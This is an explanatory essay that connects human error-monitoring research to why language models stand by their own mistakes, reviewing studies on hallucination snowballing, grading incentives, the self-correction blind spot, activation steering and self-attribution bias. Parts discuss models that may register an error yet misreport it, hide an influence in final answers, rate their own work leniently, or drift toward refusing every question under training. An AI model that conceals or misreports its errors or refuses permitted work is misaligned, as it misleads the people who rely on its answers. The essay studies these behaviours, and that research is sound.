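Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed in 2002 that the ERN reflects a reward prediction error, meaning the difference between how well things went and how well the brain expected them to go:

$$\delta = \text{outcome} - \text{expected outcome}$$

Suppose a correct response counts as 1 and an error as 0. Someone who is usually right 90% of the time expects 0.9, so an error gives a δ of −0.9. For someone who is right half the time, an error gives a δ of only −0.5. According to the theory, as Manoach and Agam summarise it, a negative δ briefly reduces the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. The drop releases neurons in the anterior cingulate from inhibition, and their activity produces the ERN. The signal would serve to weaken the link between the stimulus and the wrong response, so that the person does better next time, and it could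 do this without the person being aware of it. Some papers on language models have borrowed the term "dopamine neurons" from this line of research.

The ERN is larger when errors are rare and when they have worse consequences, as the prediction-error theory implies. It is also larger when people correct their errors, which fits conflict theory well. The two theories are hard to separate because both conflict and disappointment tend to be greatest when someone who knows the right response makes the wrong one.

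### Awareness without the early signal

Both theories, and the older mismatch account, require the brain to have some representation of the right response. So the ERN should disappear when people are sure they were wrong but don't know what was right. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues created that situation with a version of the flanker task in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (2025).

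Participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys to identify the middle one. The six surrounding letters were identical and always belonged to a different key from the middle letter. The researchers told participants that pressing the key for the surrounding letters was always an error. On two-thirds of the trials, the middle letter appeared for 133 or 250 ms before a meaningless pattern covered it. On the rest, only the pattern appeared in the middle. A participant who then pressed the key for the surrounding letters could infer that this was wrong but could not know which of the other two keys was right. After each response, participants judged it as "correct", "error" or "don't know".

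Of the 33 participants, 21 were good at detecting these errors, and the main analysis covers only them. They reported 81.6% of the errors they made when the middle letter was invisible, about the same as the 84% of errors of this kind they reported when it was visible. When they pressed one of the other keys without having seen a letter, they answered "don't know" 93% of the time. So they were using the rule and not just reporting more errors whenever the letter was missing.

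When people reported errors made with an invisible letter, the early potential (ERN) averaged −0.08 µV, indistinguishable from zero. The later potential (Pe) was 2.43 µV, close to the 2.75 µV for reported errors with a visible letter. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (2015) similarly found that damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate impaired rapid error monitoring but left people able to report their errors.

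The 2025 result has some weak points. The 12 excluded participants detected errors about as well as the others when the letter was visible, but reported few of them when it was not. They may have ignored the rule, or they may rely more on the early signal than other people do. An invisible letter leaves no correct responses to subtract, so the researchers subtracted correct responses from the 133 ms trials. When they used those from the 250 ms trials instead, they found a significant negativity of −0.55 µV. They attribute this to a difference between the two baselines, which is plausible because shortening the display from 250 to 133 ms already reduced the ERN from −1.75 to −0.55 µV. The test of whether display time affected the ERN and the Pe differently also just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The experiment is good evidence that awareness does not need a normal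 ERN. It is weaker evidence that the ERN was entirely absent, and it does not rule out that the ERN helps people notice errors in other tasks.

### Noticing an error as a decision

If several kinds of information can make someone aware of an error, the brain needs a way to combine them. Marco Steinhauser and Nick Yeung treat awareness as the result of a second decision. After a response, evidence that it was wrong accumulates, and the person reports an error if the total reaches a criterion. They argue that the Pe reflects this accumulated evidence.

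The Pe could instead reflect people's conclusion that they were wrong. In an experiment published in 2010, Steinhauser and Yeung distinguished between these possibilities by changing how much evidence people required before reporting an error. A stricter criterion led to fewer reports. If the Pe reflected the conclusion, its average over all errors should have fallen too, but it did not. Among reported errors alone, the Pe was larger under the stricter criterion, as expected if people reported only the errors for which they had strong evidence.

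Their 2012 experiment varied the evidence instead. Eighteen people judged which of two boxes was brighter, under high or low time pressure, and then reported any errors. The accumulation models imply that people who take more time are worse at noticing their errors, because the wrong response has built up a larger lead by the time they choose it, and later evidence takes longer to overturn that lead. With less time pressure, people made fewer errors (21.5% instead of 33.1%) but reported a somewhat smaller share of them (76.6% instead of 81.7%), and the Pe fell from 1.81 to 1.25 µV.

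The signal-detection measures fit this account less well. Sensitivity (d') barely changed, from 3.23 to 3.15, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.56 to 0.73. A "hit" here is a reported error, so these figures alone suggest that people became more reluctant to report errors rather than less able to detect them. But estimates of d' are unreliable when false alarms are very rare, and people wrongly reported an error after fewer than 2% of correct responses. The smaller Pe is a better reason to think that the evidence itself was weaker.

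The timing of the Pe also supports the account. *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) discusses an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which people pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error. The Pe was more closely tied to this button press than to the error itself, and it predicted the press well in advance. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy, 2021) adds that the Pe grows steadily as people's confidence falls. The evidence might come from further processing of the stimulus, a memory of it, conflict between responses, bodily changes such as a slower heartbeat, or the time the choice took. In Dumsky's task, it could come from knowing the rule.

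### One signal to choose and another to judge

An accumulating signal explains when people report an error, but not why the evidence for judging a choice can conflict with the evidence that produced it. Fleming and Daw (2017) give a mathematical account of this in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In their second-order model, one signal determines the choice and a second, correlated signal is used to judge it. The brain then estimates the chance that the choice was right much as it would for another person's choice, by combining what it knows with what that person did.

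Suppose that something is moving right (d = +1) or left (d = −1), and that the two are equally likely. The choosing signal is d plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The choice a is +1 if this signal is above zero and −1 otherwise, which makes it right 84.1% of the time. The judging signal x is also d plus noise of the same size. If the choice was +1, the odds that it was right are

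$$\frac{P(d=+1\mid x,a=+1)}{P(d=-1\mid x,a=+1)} = \frac{P(x\mid d=+1)}{P(x\mid d=-1)} \times \frac{P(a=+1\mid x,d=+1)}{P(a=+1\mid x,d=-1)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from the judging signal, which equals $e^{2x}$ for noise of this size. The other ratio is the evidence from the choice itself, since a choice is more likely to be correct if the system that made it is usually right.

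If the noise in the two signals is independent and the judging signal reads −1.5, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The judging signal gives odds of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.050, strongly in favour of left.
2. The system chooses +1 with probability 0.841 when +1 is right and 0.159 when it is wrong, so the choice contributes odds of 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3, in favour of right.
3. The combined odds are about 0.264, which is a probability of 0.264/1.264, or about 0.21.

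The system should therefore conclude that it was probably wrong and report an error. Based on the judging signal alone, the probability that the choice was correct would have been about 0.05, so having made the choice raises the system's confidence in it.

Now suppose the two signals are identical. A reading of −1.5 would have led the system to choose −1. If it chose +1, the reading $x$ must have been above zero, and the probability of being right is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is never below 0.5. For example, a reading of 0.1 gives 0.55. Such a system can be very unsure of its choice, but it can never calculate that the other option was more likely.

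Between these extremes, the system catches more of its errors when the noise in its judging signal is less correlated with the noise in the signal behind its choice. With independent noise and a cut-off at 0.5, it reports about 57% of its errors and wrongly reports about 3% of its correct choices. With a correlation of 0.5, it reports only about 34% of its errors, even though its choices are just as accurate and its judging signal is no noisier.

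The judging signal need not come from a separate part of the brain. Fleming and Daw also describe a simpler "postdecisional" model, in which it is the original signal plus evidence that arrives after the choice. If the first reading was 0.3 and a new, independent reading is −1.2, the total is −0.9, and the probability that +1 was right falls to about 0.14. This is close to the conflict theory's description of someone who answers too soon and keeps processing.

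A less obvious prediction of the second-order model is that people should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones if they rate their confidence after choosing than before, because the choice is itself evidence. An anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues found this, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) found in two experiments that people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own action. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a choice, but only one of those two experiments found this. These results suggest that people use their actions as evidence, but they don't establish that the brain performs the model's particular calculation.

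The limit of 0.5 applies only to choices between two options. Someone who picks 1867 from ten possible dates with 30% confidence can say that the answer is probably wrong, even with a single signal. But that signal cannot make another date seem more likely than the one it led the person to choose. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether they have anything like a second signal.

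### From brain potentials to probes

People can have an error signal for an error they do not report, so it is reasonable to look for one in a model that never reports its errors. The human experiments also show that we can't safely infer one step, such as noticing or reporting an error, from another, such as correcting it. The students who looked the wrong way corrected errors they did not report. In the second experiment by Wessel and colleagues, people failed to correct about 30% of the errors they noticed, compared with about 13% of those they missed. The experiments by Li and by Wu and colleagues found similar gaps between reporting and correcting in language models.

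A brain potential and a probe score are different kinds of measurement. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a voltage produced by very large numbers of neurons. Researchers usually average many trials to detect it, and can see it in the averages without fitting anything to the data. A probe reads the exact activations behind a single answer, but researchers have to fit it to examples first.

The nearest human equivalent of a probe on a model's activations is the classifier that Steinhauser and Yeung fitted to single trials in 2012. It computed a weighted sum of the voltages at 64 electrodes, between 250 and 350 ms after each response, to tell errors from correct responses. Its AUROC was only 0.61, although its output was higher for the errors that people went on to report. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would not show that a model has more information about its errors than a person does,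 because the skull blurs the brain's activity and the tasks are different. Experiments on models have a clear advantage, because a researcher can change an activation and run exactly the same question again but cannot repeat a volunteer's trial with a different error signal.

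## Theories of why a language model would stand by an error

A model that confirms its wrong date for the Suez Canal writes the same words whether it had no sign of the error, had one that never affected the reply, or had one and hid it. At least five explanations fit such a reply:

1. The model has no separate signal for judging an answer, only the one that chose it.
2. A signal exists inside the model but does not reach the text.
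3. The signal reaches the text only when the error appears to be someone else's.
4. Training text and grading favour confident, consistent answers.
5. The model registers the error and misreports it.

Each explanation rules out some results, so experiments can count against it.

### One signal for answering and judging

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a system can reject its own choice between two options only if it judges the choice using a different signal from the one it used to choose. Kumaran and colleagues apply this to language models, taking the choosing signal to be the probabilities a model gave to the tokens of its answer. If the model always picks the most probable token, those probabilities favour the answer it wrote and give no reason to prefer another. The researchers compare writing an answer to recall and judging it to recognition. A system with a single signal has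 only recall, whereas a person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

If this explanation is right, token probabilities should predict the model's verdicts on its answers as well as any other measure of its confidence does. They did not in Kumaran's trivia experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones the model would endorse no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), while the confidence it had stated earlier reached 0.74. Stated confidence and the verdict are both verbal judgments of the same answer, so a shared habit of speech could explain some of that link. Still, the strict version of the explanation looks wrong for this model. A looser version, in which a second signal exists but is too weak to catch most errors, is consistent with the model endorsing 68% of its wrong answers.

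The single-signal explanation also has a gap, because a program picks tokens one at a time and can miss the most probable full answer. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5 and "Jane" 0.4 as the first word of a novelist's name. If "Dickens" then has a probability of 0.6, the full name has 0.3, while "Jane Austen" has about 0.4 if "Austen" is nearly certain to follow "Jane". A program that always picks the most probable next token writes "Charles Dickens", even though "Jane Austen" is more probable as a full name. Many chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, so they sometimes write a less probable answer. The explanation can therefore still hold if a model occasionally rejects its own answer.

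A model may also have a usable signal of its error only briefly. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of open models with those of a stronger model. When a model began an unsupported claim, its uncertainty and its disagreement with the stronger model both rose. The uncertainty fell by half within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to do so. A check based on the model's uncertainty would therefore find little wrong a few words later. Chakrabarti calls the remaining disagreement invisible to the model, but that is partly true by definition, because the disagreement is calculated using the stronger model's probabilities. The model's activations could still contain information that correlates with the disagreement.

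### A signal that stays inside

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) distinguishes information that a system contains, information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and information that affects whether it judges those conclusions justified. A signal can therefore affect which conclusions a model keeps without leading it to report an error. For example, a model might drop the date 1867 without calling it wrong, much as the students in the eye-movement experiment corrected errors they did not report.

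This explanation predicts that a probe can separate wrong answers from right ones even among the answers the model endorses. If good probes at every layer and position had an AUROC near 0.5 on those answers, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. A high AUROC is only weak evidence for it, and comparing probe scores with written answers can mislead. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B told hazardous clinical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the flagging rate depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. If scores for hazardous and harmless cases followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector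 with the same AUROC would also flag 45% of hazards at a threshold that gave false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless cases.

The information may also reach the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues found that in the small model that said "yes" to every conclusion, these scores still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones (an AUROC of 0.887). The information was lost only when the program turned the scores into a word.

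Or the probe may detect something other than the error. Goel and colleagues' probe detected corrupted context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

Researchers can also add the missing information to the text themselves. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe flagged suspect steps and the researchers prompted the model to recheck them. The model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 real errors and left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged. If the model had lacked only the warning, it should have corrected more. However, it also has to be able to do a sum to correct it, so the result is better evidence about whether the model can fix errors than about whether it reports them.

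Agolli objects instead to the assumption that a model's conclusions should follow its self-assessments. The process that keeps a conclusion may have better information than the process that judges it. A developer who rewards agreement between the two may also just teach the model to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

### Errors that appear to be someone else's

In some experiments, models correct an error in a user's message more often than the same error in their own turn. Researchers call this difference the self-correction blind spot. According to the ownership explanation, the markers that divide a chat into turns determine whether the error signal affects the verdict. If so, moving an answer from the model's turn to the user's, without changing a word, should make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would appear as higher sensitivity (d'). If the model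 instead becomes readier to reject right and wrong answers alike, the move has only shifted its criterion, perhaps because models treat users' claims with more suspicion.

A test of whether ownership matters has to present the same words as the model's own and as someone else's, because a model's own errors are unusually hard for it to reject. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma's d' was 1.67 for its own answers. For answers it had not written, d' was 2.57 when the wrong ones were highly plausible and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. Not all of this difference should be credited to ownership. The model wrote its wrong answers because it found them more probable than the alternatives, so they would probably seem plausible to it whoever's turn they appeared in.

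Models also accept many errors that other people wrote. *PHRBench* (2026) added a short passage to each of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The passage was either true or contained one deliberate falsehood. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false passages than with the true ones. Part of this gap may exist because the true passages helped, and nobody had asked the models to check the passages. Models rarely corrected the falsehood and then reached the right answer. Larger models corrected falsehoods more often, but in several families they also lost more accuracy. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a user's question about an image presupposed something that was not in it, and models tended to go along with this in later turns of the conversation.

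Models might also learn from training conversations to treat their own errors differently from a user's. If those conversations often show an assistant correcting a user but seldom show one correcting itself, a model could pick up that pattern without having any special way of handling its own work.

### Training that favours confident, consistent answers

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, in which an assertion is usually followed by support. Someone who writes that a number is not prime, for example, goes on to give its factors, which they found before writing the sentence. Writers who notice that a claim is false usually delete it, so published text contains few false claims followed by a retraction. Asked whether a number is prime, a model trained on such text can write "No" without having found any factors. The most probable continuation is then a reason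 for "No", so the model supplies one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this in terms of associations, where false text in the context strengthens the link to further false text.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested the idea on ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a model. The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

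- whether a number was prime (it always was);
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had);
- whether a series of flights linked two cities (none did).

These problems need several steps of work, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT answered about 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 about 83%, and they justified every wrong answer. The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims in its own justifications. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. In one case GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. When asked separately, it said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

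The recognition rates cover only false claims. For the prime numbers, the right verdict on a proposed factor was always "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well without being good at arithmetic. The new conversation also removed both the first answer and the sign that the model had written the claim, so the study's results cannot separate the effects of consistency and ownership. Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the errors to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, and reasoning models now work in that order by default. But snowballing persisted in the remaining errors. GPT-4 made 58, and 55 of them included a false claim that it rejected when shown the claim alone.

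Chakrabarti later found a related pattern in long factual answers. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still less likely than the smallest to make an unsupported claim in both situations. After a supported claim, its chance of making an unsupported one was 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios gives chances of about 0.50 and 0.80 after an unsupported claim.

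False claims may also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder. To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti used the stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between two claims, which prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications. This is better evidence that one false claim leads to another, although the stronger model may also have contributed knowledge. Even if the first claim does lead to the second, the second need not defend it.

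A language model's expressions of doubt can also be habits learned from its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained on classical Chinese. The model assigned lower probability to invented historical events than to real ones, but it hedged more on questions it could answer than on those it could not. The paper attributes this to the training texts, in which hedging is a rhetorical convention.

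#### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading encourages models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right therefore expects a higher score from guessing (p points) than from abstaining (0 points). Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

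They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 points without the penalty. With it, the model expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should say "I don't know".

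| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations presumably influence models through developers, who keep the methods that score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and a reward model (a program trained to imitate their ratings) passes that preference on to the language model.

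The grading argument explains why a model writes 1867 instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues analyse only the decision to answer, so extending their argument to the next turn, where the model confirms 1867, is an inference. Taken literally, their scoring favours correction. If the model checks its answer and gives 1867 a 30% chance and 1869 a 40% chance, it should switch whenever the grader counts only the final answer. The argument needs a further assumption to explain defended errors, such as that a habit of sounding certain carries over from first answers to later ones.

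The training explanation predicts that changing the training text or the rewards, without changing what a model knows, will change how often it defends errors. A narrower test is to compare a chatbot with the base model it was built from, which has learned only to predict text. If the base model defends its errors as often as the chatbot does, evaluations and raters cannot be the main cause, though the training text still could be.

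Rewards affect first answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained with penalties for errors can drift towards refusing every question. As it does, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

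Stating the penalty in a prompt does much less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered their abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, while adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised it from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. These models were evidently not calculating expected scores as they answered. This does not refute the grading argument, which concerns habits learned in training. Moon also notes that four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose.

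### Registering an error and misreporting it

Only this last explanation resembles lying. The model would have to represent 1867 as wrong, have that information available when it writes its verdict, and still write "yes" because something favours the false report. If researchers removed that influence, for example by rewarding honest admissions, the model's verdicts should become much more accurate without any new knowledge. If the information never reached the verdict, the same reward would mostly make the model label more of its answers wrong, including correct ones, with little change in d', which measures how well it separates errors from correct answers.

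A model might also acknowledge something in its reasoning but leave it out of its final answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a model trained to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced its answer. The model distinguished influenced from uninfluenced answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50, or chance, in its final answers. Concealment would produce this pattern, but given how the researchers trained the model, it seems more likely that the model learned the skill for its reasoning and did not carry it over to its final answers.

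Several writers think the word "lying" overstates how much models care about the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care what is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings produces this indifference because the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone. That is somewhat overstated, since a rater who spots a false date can lower the answer's score. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports experiments on Llama models in support of a similar view. If these papers are right, a model can defend an error without having detected it, because of how it was trained.

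There is also little sign that models protect their record once a user has told them the right answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the right answer and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. Their errors had already been revealed by then, so this is weak evidence about errors that nobody has pointed out. The models' admissions were not very informative either. DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotypes most often, in 68 of its 114 sessions, and its judgments were also the most affected by the stereotype. Its admissions may be plausible text, just as a defence is.

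### Explanations that can be true together

The single-signal explanation conflicts with the three that require an error signal when they are applied to the same wrong answer, but all four can be true across different errors. For example, a model may have no way to judge a canal date it never learned, yet have a clear signal that it made a mistake in adding numbers. Ownership could be one form of blocking, in which the turn markers determine whether the signal gets through. Misreporting differs from blocking because it requires the signal to have reached the process that writes the verdict.

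The training explanation can combine with any of the others, because it concerns where a model's behaviour came from. Training might have left a model without a signal for judging its answers, taught it to ignore that signal in its own turn, or rewarded it for hiding the signal. An experiment that averages over thousands of questions may therefore mix errors with different causes, and evidence against an explanation on trivia questions does not necessarily count against it on long proofs.

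## Experiments that present the same answer as the model's own or someone else's

If ownership determines whether an error signal affects a model's reply, the model should treat the same wrong answer differently depending on whose it appears to be. Researchers have tested this by letting models continue after a wrong answer, asking them to rate finished work, and giving them a second chance to choose between two options. In all three kinds of test, models were more lenient toward their own answers. The degree of leniency depended on who had actually made the error and what the model had to do about it.

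### The same mistake in the user's turn and the model's turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places identical mistakes either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In Tsui's example, a user asks for the sum of 1 + 1, and the model's turn is prefilled with the answer 3. The model can continue from there, but it ends its turn without comment. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrects the user in a new turn.

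The mistakes came from three test sets. One has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Another has 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error. The last has 448 harder mathematics problems, with errors that language models had really made. A model succeeded if it reached the right final answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

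$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's turn}}$$

On the trivial questions, the small Meta model Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 13.6% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.136/0.797, or about 83%. A value of zero would mean where the error appeared made no difference, and a negative value would mean the model did better with errors in its own turn.

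The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models, but the models varied widely. When the trivial errors were in their own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 97.6% of the time, while two Qwen3 models did so 0.4% of the time. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can make a small difference look large. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder mathematics, but its accuracy there was only 18.1% even when the error was in the user's turn.

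This table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models, including when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's turn.

| Test set | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, "Wait" added | Model's turn, "However" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 60.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.8% |

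The two versions differ in more than the apparent speaker. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to reply, and it does so in a new turn. When the error is in the model's own turn, the answer already looks complete and nobody has asked for a check, so the model can naturally stop there. Tsui acknowledges that role and turn position change together in this design, and limits the conclusions to "conversational role" rather than authorship. The test sets also contain only wrong answers, so a shift in the model's criterion for calling an answer wrong could produce a large blind spot by itself.

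*The Self-Correction Illusion* removes one of these problems by asking the model to audit the work in every condition. The researchers put a wrong claim in the model's own thoughts, then in some conditions repeated it word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. Repeating the claim as if from another source raised this rate significantly in 10 of the 12, by 23 to 93 percentage points with the most effective source. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the wrong claims in its own mathematical reasoning, but 86.7% of them when a memory entry repeated them.

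Repeating a claim just before the request for an audit also draws attention to it, and the condition with the lowest rate had no repetition. The researchers partly addressed this with one model by repeating the claim inside plain brackets or tags that assigned it no role. They concluded that some of the gain came from setting the claim apart and the rest came from the role. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the large gains are in error reports and not necessarily in corrections.

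### "Wait" and the lack of corrections in training text

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the trivial questions, it made accuracy higher than when the error was in the user's turn. The models evidently could solve most of these problems after an error in their own turn, so lack of ability cannot explain most of the failures.

But "Wait" also hints that the answer is wrong, because people tend to write it when they have spotted a problem. Every answer in these test sets contains an error, so a model that reworked its answer whenever the word appeared would score well without detecting anything. To find out whether the word improves detection, a researcher would also have to add it after correct answers and count how many the model abandons.

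Tsui attributes the blind spot to training text that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. To check this, Tsui counted seven expressions, including "Wait", "But", "Hold on" and "Hmm", in eight datasets that developers use to train chatbots. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none of them, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much longer texts, which accounts for some of the difference, and a word like "But" often has nothing to do with a correction. Still, a median of zero means that the ordinary datasets contain few examples of writers correcting themselves.

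Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

| Test set | Error in model's turn, before and after training | Error in user's turn, before and after | Blind spot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 83% → 9% |
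| School mathematics | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 89% → 21% |

Most of this improvement is real, because accuracy after errors in the model's own turn rose steeply on all three sets. But on two of them the model also became worse at correcting the user, which lowered the measured blind spot further. If it had corrected the user as well as before, the blind spot would have fallen to 22% instead of 9% on the trivial questions, and to 44% instead of 35% on school mathematics.

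The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of training text can change how a model continues after an error. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such text caused the blind spot, since adding the text could help even if the blind spot had another cause. The model may also have learned to start again out of habit, rather than to better recognize which answers need redoing.

### Pushing activations towards the user's turn

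The two versions of each problem contain the same error, so the difference between the model's activations in the two should mostly reflect where the error appears. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and averaged the differences to get a direction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{model's turn}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

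Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Subtracting a multiple of **d** while the model processes an error in its own turn moves its activations towards those it usually has for an error in the user's turn.

On school mathematics, subtracting three times **d** raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting five times **d** raised it to 31.4%. Its accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn, so steering closed less than half of the gap. Adding three times **d** reduced Llama's accuracy to zero, while steering with a random direction of the same size made no difference. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4% when three times **d** was subtracted and to 60.8% with five times, but adding five times **d** also raised it, to 27.6%. The direction found on school mathematics also helped both models with the harder problems.

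The results on the trivial questions were less clear. Steering raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6% at a strength of three, but only to 27.3% at five. The random direction reduced accuracy to zero at a strength of three. Almost any large change to the activations seems to disrupt Llama on these questions, so comparing steering with the random direction exaggerates steering's benefit.

At the highest steering strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error, as if its own answer were a message to reply to. This suggests that **d** may represent the start of a new reply at least as much as the idea that someone else wrote the answer. The direction also carries no information about whether an answer is right, since every answer used to compute it was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that information about the turn affects whether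 these models correct an error, but it does not identify an error signal that the turn was blocking.

"Wait" seems to work in a different way. It substantially improved both models' corrections, but moved their activations only as far as a steering strength of 0.09 would in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen.

### Errors the models really made

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so Tsui also collected wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is zero for these answers by definition, which makes the blind-spot formula useless. The test instead measures how many of the errors the same model corrects when they appear in the user's turn.

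The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors across six tests, which had 76 to 274 errors each. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer for 65.2% of the inserted school-mathematics errors, but for only 4.3% and 9.9% of its own errors in two collections of mathematics problems. The difficulty of the problems explains a little of this. After Tsui removed the olympiad-level problems from one collection, the three models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of the remaining errors.

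Tsui describes these results as a lower bound on the share of a model's own errors that it had enough knowledge to catch. The effect of ownership could be smaller than the results suggest, because moving an answer to the user's turn also gives the model another attempt at the question, which would correct some errors regardless of who seemed to have made them. Tsui also says that the 64.5% average reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. Changing the speaker evidently would not fix most of these small models' natural errors.

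### Ratings of a model's own code and actions

Tsui counts a success only when the model reaches the right answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, instead asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate work from 0 to 10. In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix a reported problem. The problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch works.

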